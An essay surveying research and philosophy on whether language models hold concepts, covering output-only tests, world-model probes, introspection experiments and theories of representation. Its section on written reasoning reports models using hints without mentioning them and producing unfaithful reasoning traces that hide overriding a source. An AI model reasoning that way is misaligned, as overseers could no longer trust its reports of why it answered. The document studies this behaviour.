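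A good translation from one model's vectors to another's may show only that the first model's vectors contain enough information to reconstruct the second's. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Hidden layers that kept information irrelevant to their own task were especially good at predicting the hidden layers of networks that computed a different function.

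Translating an intervention from one model to another would be more informative. Researchers could find the directions for SPIDER and ANT in one model, translate both into a second model, and swap them there. If the second model then answered questions about a spider's legs, wings and nest as if they were about an ant, the two models would share a concept that both use, which neither similar outputs nor similar neighbours can show.

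## What can be tested when only the outputs are available?

Most people who use a commercial language model can see only the text it returns, not its activations. Two networks can give identical outputs and work differently inside, so answers alone can't reveal how a model represents a concept. A tester can still use them to check whether the model applies the concept consistently, though how closely depends on what the provider allows.

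### Grades of access

A single answer from a language model is only one sample, because these models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated a capacity for each model from one reply at each of many prompt lengths, then repeated the procedure five times on ten models. A single estimate could differ by 20–30% from the others for the same model. Only one of the ten could be run at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, and its estimates still varied the most.

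Repeated sampling shows which answers are common but says little about rare ones. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent samples is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which falls to about 5% when $p = 3/n$. Gemma's failure to write "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts therefore shows only that the answer's probability was probably below 0.3%.

With full output probabilities, a tester can compare even very unlikely answers and measure an ability without asking the model to display it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that models usually scored higher on tests of linguistic ability when researchers used the probabilities directly than when they asked in a prompt. For Gemma 3 models without chat training, in the best-resourced languages, the accuracy gap was 0.473 with 1 billion parameters and 0.070 with 27 billion.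 A small model's wrong answer to a prompt may therefore reflect how it handles the question more than whether it has the ability being tested.

Some providers also let customers retrain a model on their own examples without showing them its weights or activations. A tester can then see how the model extends a few new examples to other cases, which depends on what it learned before.

### Concepts that models can define but not apply

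Teachers often infer from a few good answers that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

They call a set of questions $S$ a *keystone* if no person can answer all of it correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. Then for every $f$ in $F_h$,

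$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

(A keystone also has to be as small as possible.) A model's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, and then passing the test doesn't guarantee that the model understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting failures *potemkins*, after the sham villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

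They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

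The first rate is twice the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. An online critique, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look worse. The objection is fair for the first task, but the critique halves all three rates even though the original table doubled only the first.

Its more serious objection is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Without human scores, the results show that models misapply concepts they can define, but not that they do so in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

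They also tried a stricter keystone that added classification questions to the definition, but later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time, so this score can make a fairly reliable model look poor.

Another of their tests needs no human scores, because it looks for contradictions between a model's own responses, and at least one of two contradictory responses must be wrong. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the example fitted. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a related test, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers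 are third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong.

These models are now old, but newer work still finds such gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a character's mental state and then use it to answer questions about behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right. On another benchmark, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

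The researchers could also close part of the gap by intervening, which suggests that the models sometimes had an ability they weren't using. Similarly, in the *reversal curse*, a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models reverse facts easily when the prompt contains them. A failure can therefore show that a model doesn't apply a concept consistently without showing that it lacks the concept.

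### Does a route planner have a map?

Another way to test for a shared concept is to look for a *world model*, a representation of the situation that the data describe. One test is whether the next step a model produces is possible in that situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can be far too easy. Its example is an imaginary version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

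They proposed two harder tests. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that a model accepts after a sequence $s$, meaning that it gives every token at least some minimum probability. If two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same situation, the model should accept the same continuations after both:

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

*Compression* requires that if two sequences lead to the same situation, the model accepts the same continuations after both. This is close to invariance, tested using only the model's outputs. *Distinction* requires that if two sequences lead to different situations, the model accepts a continuation that is possible in only one of them after the sequence that leads there, and rejects it after the other.

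Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, some based on the shortest routes between taxi pickups and drop-offs and some on random walks. The first two results below come from older tests, one of which reads the model's location from its activations:

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current location | 0.91 | 0.99 |
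| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (share of differences found) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, fewer than 10% of routes were valid. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns at random.

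The exact scores depend on the minimum probability. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction score to 0.11. The detour results don't depend on this minimum, because they measure whether the model reaches its destination.

Internal evidence alone can be misleading. A linear probe could read the location from the first model's internal state 91% of the time, but the model rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. It encoded the location but did not use it as a map would require.

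### Good orbits, bad physics

Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns, and Newton later explained them with forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

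They then retrained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. If the model had represented the positions, velocities and masses that Newtonian mechanics uses, a few examples should have been enough to learn this. Instead, its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including

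$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the training data may contain little information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. When a star is much heavier than a planet, the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But this can't explain every error, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could work out from the positions.

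A more general version of the test uses many small, artificial tasks. The researchers give each situation a random label, retrain the model on a few examples, and check whether it gives the same label to different inputs that lead to the same situation. They call this an *inductive bias probe* because it shows what kinds of rules a model tends to learn from limited data. It requires retraining the model but uses only its outputs.

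A bad result shows that a model doesn't readily build on the proposed world model. The model might still represent the orbit in some other compact way, perhaps closer to Kepler's ellipses. It might also contain the right variables but not use them when it is retrained.

### The board inside an Othello player

In the board game Othello, players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's pieces. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

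*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a neural network to a crow outside a window that hears two people call out their moves in a board game. The crow starts calling out legal moves itself, and the players then find seeds on the windowsill, arranged to show the current board. The calls suggest that the crow is keeping track of the game, but the seeds are more direct evidence.

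*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board from inside OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in Othello. The probe identifies whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds the opponent's. Changing these values inside the network changed the moves it predicted. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models also learned the board's layout. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned more than one variant of the game, and the internal directions representing one variant's board could steer play in a second variant almost as well as the second variant's own directions.

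The evidence from outputs is more mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) compared two Othello networks, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. The two scored similarly on older tests, including a probe for the board, but their compression scores were 0.98 for the synthetic network and 0.00 for the championship network. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves, the synthetic network still completed nearly all its games legally, while the championship network completed about 5%.

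The 2025 retraining tests, which used networks trained on 20 million games, gave less favourable results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained one at 0.708. It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained one's 0.843. It tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, so it often kept only the information it needed to choose a legal move.

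These results are compatible, because a network can track the board and use it to choose moves without drawing on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues' networks may also have tracked the board less accurately, since their top move was legal only about 90% of the time.

### Asking the model about itself

A simpler approach is to ask a model what it is representing. But models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can give a convincing description that has nothing to do with its activations. Researchers need to experiment on the model's internals at least once to know whether to trust such reports.

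*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. For each of 50 words, Lindsey computed a direction and added it to a Claude model's activations. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. This requirement excludes cases where the model infers the injection from a word it has already written.

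Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

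*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the effect in open models too. Several prompts produced no false alarms, though others produced some. Before chat training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the chat-trained model, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more than they normally report.

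A model can detect that a concept has been injected without knowing which one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and identification to largely separate parts of the network, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model might only be noticing that something is odd. It proposes comparing injections with equally odd prompts, since a model that can introspect should be able to tell them apart. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't do this reliably.

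A model's failure to report a state also isn't good evidence that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training it hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

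Researchers can use outputs alone to test whether a model has *privileged access* to its own states. If it does, it should describe them better than an observer with the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly reported its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Another model could infer the setting equally well from the same prompt and sentence, so the report didn't require introspection.

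### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a tester more text to examine. Researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint affected it, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests of this kind in which models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

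Contradictory answers can also be a sign that something other than the facts determined them. If a model argues in one conversation that river A is longer than river B, and in another that B is longer than A, at least one argument is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at length generally did better than others, but their reasoning wasn't entirely faithful.

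The problem persists in 2026, although its size depends on the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source they had to work from. In 65.1% of its traces for sources that the study classed as opposing, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. A reader of the traces who knew the original instructions could catch the first kind of failure, but would probably miss the second.

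The rest of a model's written reasoning can be true even if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Similarly, a person can give the real steps of a calculation without mentioning that a friend's guess prompted them to check it. A model can also mention a hint without using it, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint mattered. Comparing answers with and without the hint therefore gives better evidence of the hint's influence than the reasoning does.

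### What a pattern of answers can establish

Suppose a tester writes 100 vague descriptions of small animals that catch prey in webs. For each one, she asks the model in separate conversations how many legs the animal has, how many pairs of legs it has, whether it has antennae, and whether it is an insect. If the model repeatedly answers "eight legs" and "three pairs" for the same description, she can conclude without seeing inside the network that it isn't applying SPIDER consistently.

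Now suppose the model gets all four answers wrong for the same ten descriptions, and each time they fit an insect. If four separate rules each failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together for only

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

of descriptions, or one in 10,000. A single internal variable that sometimes takes the value INSECT instead of SPIDER explains the pattern much better. The errors are as informative as the correct answers here, for the same reason that a teacher can recognise a student's mistaken idea of a haiku.

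The tester still can't tell where this variable is in the network, or whether it is a direction, a group of neurons or something else. She also can't rule out a patchwork of separate rules that share no concept. Four such rules could all respond to the same misleading word in a description, and would then fail together. She can make a patchwork less likely by changing the wording and adding new questions, but a larger one could always produce the same answers.

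Outputs can give fairly strong support to the claim that a model holds content it doesn't express, at least when that content comes from the prompt. If a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer and the model never mentions the hint, it must have used information that it didn't express. The support is moderate for content that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as the concept SPIDER, because it rests on an inference to the best explanation.

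Outputs can give moderate support at best for invariance. A model with a shared representation would answer consistently across languages, wordings and ways of reaching the same situation, but a model with separate representations could too. Inconsistent answers can refute the claim that the model behaves as if it had a shared representation.

Output tests give only weak evidence that a model controls concepts independently. A tester can ask for the same message in French or in a friendlier tone, and find that the model changes the language or tone and keeps the message. This shows that features of the output can vary independently, but the network that learned to draw the skull shows that orderly outputs can come from entangled internal representations.

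Outputs alone can't show that a model's representations differ in kind from tendencies to produce certain outputs under certain conditions, because every result a tester collects from outputs is itself such a tendency.

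## Do such representations count as concepts?

Tests on outputs can't establish a difference in kind. Experiments on activations can show that a direction carries information about France and that changing it changes a model's answers, but people who accept both results still disagree about whether the model has the concept FRANCE. The disagreement is partly about the word "concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* notes that it has become a term of art, and that disputes about it often reflect opposing approaches to the mind, to language and even to philosophy.

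### When does a direction represent France?

A weaker question to settle first is whether the direction represents France at all. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for claims about representation: the information condition, the use condition and the capacity to be wrong.

Carrying information is easy. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $R$ is whether the direction is active and $z$ is whether a passage is about France, the information is

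$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. In a made-up collection, half the passages are about France, and the direction is active in 90% of those and 10% of the others. It then carries about 0.53 bits about France. But if 60% of the French passages and 30% of the others mention the euro, it also carries about 0.04 bits about the euro. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody who navigates with it relies on that information.

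The France-to-China swaps in Claude are evidence of use. Harding ties use to a particular task, but Yetman thinks a general account of representation should not. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude affected some tasks but not others, which gives Harding some support. A direction may therefore represent something for only one task.

It is harder to establish that such a representation can be in error. Suppose a model reads about Belgium, described only as a country with a king and many French speakers, then activates its direction for France and names Paris as the capital. The model seems to have mistaken Belgium for France, but the direction may instead stand for "France or Belgium", in which case it was right to be active and the mistake came later. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers usually settle such cases by asking what a state is *supposed* to track, and that a history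 of selection can determine this. For a language model, that history is its training, which must have pushed it away from "Paris" in texts about Belgium. This is some reason to think that the direction's function is to track France alone. But an experiment on the finished model can't show that training shaped the direction for that function.

Nicholas Shea's account of representation, which Yetman draws on, as do Millière and Buckner, allows a state to carry information in two ways. It can correlate with something, as smoke does with fire, or it can belong to a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world, as points on a map do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) cites evidence of such mirroring in Llama-2, where Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of both cities and landmarks along the same linear directions. Such correspondences are easy to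 find, so Shea also requires that the system's success depend on them. One could test this by moving the model's activation for France along those directions until a probe located the country near Japan, then checking whether the model changed its answers about France's time zone and neighbouring seas.

Shea holds that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman disagrees, because someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map helps explain that too. So Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. This seems reasonable for explaining behaviour in general, but less so for concepts, because unless some uses of the concept FRANCE are mistakes, nothing distinguishes it from FRANCE-OR-BELGIUM.

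### What more does a concept need?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate conscious thought. It uses the sounds /r/ and /l/ to show that a representation of a category need not be a concept. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the two sounds, so something in their minds must represent both categories, but they can hear the difference without being able to think about the sound /r/. The encyclopedia also separates a concept from its *conception*, the information stored with it, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The swaps in Claude fit this distinction fairly well, since replacing one vector gave the model access to a different body of information.

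Jerry Fodor held that concepts are symbols in a language of thought. The concept FRANCE would work like a word in an inner sentence, and the thought that France borders Spain would contain it as a part. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't be used to explain why people who understand "Jerry loves Paul" also understand "Paul loves Jerry" unless the networks implement a system of symbols.

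Millière and Buckner describe Feng and Steinhardt's finding that, on some tasks, language models link an entity to its attributes by adding a shared "binding ID" vector to both. In "Ann lives in France and Bo lives in China", such vectors would connect Ann with France and Bo with China. A list of words from the Jacobian lens leaves out this kind of structure. Whether the structure amounts to a language of thought is still disputed.

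Fodor's view makes clear how concepts could differ in kind from outputs. On this view, what a symbol stands for depends on its connection to something in the world, and the words it leads a system to produce are only effects. Two models with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether they contain the symbol. To establish that a model has one, researchers would need to show that some of its parts remain the same from one thought to another and that the model processes those parts according to how they are arranged.

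Gareth Evans's *generality constraint* (1982), which doesn't require an inner language, holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". Someone who can think that France is a republic and that Japan is an island country must also be able to think that France is an island country, even though that is false. With 200 countries and 1,000 properties, there are 200,000 such thoughts. A system that learned a separate response for each would have to learn all 200,000, while one with recombinable parts would need only 1,200, one for each country and property.

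To test whether a model can recombine concepts, we could tell it to suppose that France is an island country and ask whether a train could still cross from Paris to Berlin without a tunnel or a bridge. This is a better test than having it write "France is an island country", which a model can do easily. The evidence on recombination is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that transformers do almost perfectly on artificial tests that put known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely when the structures are new. Later work traced some of those failures to quirks of the tests. People aren't perfectly systematic in recombining concepts either, so it is unclear how systematic a model would have to be for its representations to count as concepts.

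Passing the test wouldn't show that FRANCE differs in kind from the settings in the simple program. That program has numbered settings for noun and language and can combine every noun with every language, yet its settings only choose words. To differ in kind, FRANCE would also have to support conclusions when it is combined with something new in a thought.

The older idea that having a concept means knowing its definition ran into trouble because philosophers produced few successful definitions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes Wittgenstein's alternative, that having a concept can consist in appreciating the role it plays. On an inferential-role view like this, having the concept FRANCE means knowing how to use it, for instance to conclude that someone in Lyon is in France and therefore in Europe. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn roles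 of this kind from text. They also noted that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something without picking out any clear object.

On an inferential-role view, FRANCE can't be separated from what a thinker does with it, just as a chess bishop can't be separated from the moves it can make, so no probe, however good, could find a concept wholly separate from its use. But a model can use a concept without saying anything. A model that gets from champagne to France and from France to Paris before it writes a word has already used FRANCE twice. The view therefore still allows a difference between having FRANCE and tending to say "France", and experiments can test that difference. If internal steps count as part of the role, Block's machine has no concepts, even though its replies are sensible.

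The view has well-known problems. If a concept's role includes all the inferences it supports, then changing any of them changes the concept. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. On this view, the edited model would have new concepts of the Eiffel Tower and Berlin, and a slightly different version of every related concept, so it is hard to describe the edit as changing what the model represents about the same tower. Defenders need to say which inferences are essential to a concept, and there is no agreed list. Millière and Buckner add that statistical patterns learned from text may imitate inferential roles without the obligation that real inferences carry. For example, someone who accepts that she is in Lyon *ought* to accept that she is in France.

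### Understanding, representation and tacit knowledge

Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models have something functionally like human concepts. They distinguish three levels of understanding. In *conceptual understanding*, a model connects many descriptions of a thing to one feature, so that "the country that makes champagne" and "la République française" both activate a FRANCE feature. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, it links features into facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and keeps up with changes. In *principled understanding*, it replaces many separate facts with a rule. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this shift in a network that first memorised answers to clock-style addition and later learned to map the numbers onto a circle.

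Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on one example for the conceptual level, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it was most strongly active only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

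The range of inputs is good evidence of invariance. The steering result shows that the feature can affect the output, though at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use. Beckmann and Queloz also connect this result with the requirement that a thinker be able to misapply a concept, but that connection seems weaker because the experimenters forced the feature on. An error the model made by itself, like the Belgian one, would be more convincing. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also rely on memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb, often alongside the better mechanisms.

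Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion, that language models have robust internal representations. They check five conditions from different theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence for each, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The evidence comes from several systems, including an Othello network, Llama-2 and GPT-3, so it doesn't show that any one state in any one model meets all five conditions.

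Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a more modest description, *tacit knowledge*, an idea from Martin Davies. It lies between merely producing outputs that fit a rule and having the rule written down, as an old-fashioned database program does. Its main requirement is *causal systematicity*, which means that one internal mechanism handles all inputs with the same meaning. Researchers can distinguish this from memorising by intervening on the network, just as they could distinguish an adding program from a table of sums. If one mechanism handles the Eiffel Tower's location, changing it should change the answer to every question about where the tower is.

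Budding's main evidence is an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model answered "Berlin" to paraphrased questions and mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, which suggests a shared mechanism behind these responses. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

Davies himself thought networks couldn't have tacit knowledge, because he required inputs with the same meaning to share a property that sends them to the same mechanism, and a network's pattern for "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close together. In a transformer, the problem is smaller than Davies supposed when the word itself is repeated, because the model looks up the same starting vector for "coffee" every time. The problem remains for paraphrases that share no words.

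Budding sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge has conceptual content. It may not, since people follow rules of grammar without having the concepts they would need to state them. A model could therefore have a single mechanism for facts about France and use it reliably, but still not have the concept FRANCE in any demanding sense.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to this approach as a way of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to models. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model believes something. Friedman and Duede argue that these methods are too fragile to support that conclusion, and that researchers must base such attributions on how a model behaves in many different settings.

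Friedman and Duede's best argument uses the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says in court, so a probe that found "client innocent" wouldn't show which she was in. We would have to watch what she does elsewhere, because belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede want similar tests of language models that vary the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the model's training.

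Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and feathers make sense only to someone who has already seen birds fly. In the same way, an activation may look like a belief or a plan only because a researcher knows too little about when the model uses it. They still want to keep internal methods as part of the work.

The argument is stronger for beliefs than for concepts. A model needs some way of representing France whether it believes or only accepts that Paris is the capital of France. Behavioural evidence also has the opposite weakness, because it can't distinguish the two networks that drew the same skull and behaved alike for every input. The two kinds of evidence bear on different questions, and researchers can combine them. For example, they could raise the stakes in a prompt, see whether the model stops asserting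 something, and check whether the corresponding direction changes.

### Can text alone connect a model to France?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the *grounding problem* to learning a language from a dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words. A model trained only on text seems to be in that position, because it learns which words go with "France" but nothing appears to connect any of them to the country. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn what words mean.

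One reply appeals to Saul Kripke's theory of names. People can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the person who first received it. Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen extend this to language models, whose words come from people who did refer to France. The usual objection is that Kripke required a speaker to *intend* to use the name as others do. Some philosophers answer that a model's design takes the place of this intention, and others that speakers don't need this intention to refer. Names that a model invents, such as those for parts of a picture it has drawn with typed characters, are harder to explain because they have no earlier use to inherit.

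These replies are mostly about the words a model produces. If they are right, a model could write a meaningful sentence about France even if nothing inside the model counted as the concept of France. This is clear in Lederman and Mahowald's version, which starts from the view that models are a cultural technology whose sentences get their meaning from the human texts they derive from.

Mollo and Millière reply that training a network to predict the next token may give its internal states only the function of tracking text. But later training rewards answers for being accurate, among other things, so it may select states because they track the world. If so, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing France. However, human raters can reward only what they think is accurate, so training might instead select states that track what raters believe about France.

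Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence about structure from Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that paired the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes. The model could then match names to codes for blues, although the examples had included no blues. It did something similar with directions on a grid, even when the experimenters had rotated the grid so that the usual names no longer fitted. The model evidently represented the relations between colours and between directions. But its success on rotated grids also shows that those relations don't determine which way is north, so the model had to get that from the examples in the prompt.

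Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues for the sceptical side differently. He treats a language model the way philosophers of science treat a city map or a model of a pendulum, as something people use to learn about something else. On his view, norms of appropriate use determine what such a model represents, so a map of Lisbon doesn't represent Brussels even if someone tries to use it there. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, chosen by its makers, and doesn't directly represent the world.

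This conflicts less with Goldstein and Levinstein than it seems to. Ruyant asks what the whole model represents for the people who use it, while they ask what its internal states represent for the model. If a travel company hired guides only to give tourists suitable answers, that purpose wouldn't determine whether a guide has a concept of France. But Ruyant's argument does count against concluding that a chatbot represents France just because it produces sentences about the country.

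Some theories of reference almost automatically make what a network's state represents different in kind from a tendency to produce outputs. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Suppose people there happen to write the same texts as people on Earth, and each planet trains the same network on them. The two networks would have identical activations and identical tendencies to produce outputs. Yet if history determines what their states stand for, those states would stand for different liquids, so what a state represents couldn't be just a tendency to produce outputs. But no experiment on the networks could detect this difference, so it gives interpretability researchers nothing to look for.

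### Facts, theories and the word "concept"

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could check, such as whether the France direction works with properties that the training text never paired with France, whether one mechanism handles all paraphrases of a question, and whether the model relies on the map-like arrangement of places. Fodor's followers and Evans's would care about different results, but they could agree on what the results were.

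The dispute about reference is different because no measurement of a model will settle it. Some people think that history determines what a state stands for, and others think that the state's inferential role does. They can agree about every activation and every answer and still disagree about what representation is, which is a real question in philosophy.

Other disagreements are largely about what the word "concept" means. If concepts have to figure in conscious thought, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's definition suggests, then a model without consciousness has none, however well its representations recombine. But Shea allows, in his reply to commentators in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, that many features of human conceptual thinking could be systematic and important without being necessary for having concepts. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*,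 the abstract of a talk, suggests that the unfamiliar ways in which models succeed and fail may make people notice features they had taken for granted when using the word.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention that models may be so unlike existing minds that there is no fact about how our present concepts of the mind apply to them. It might then be better for people to decide what they want to use the word "concept" for. A representation that can be recombined and supports inferences may be enough for predicting how a model will answer new questions about France, but many people will want more when deciding whether the model *understands* what it writes about France.
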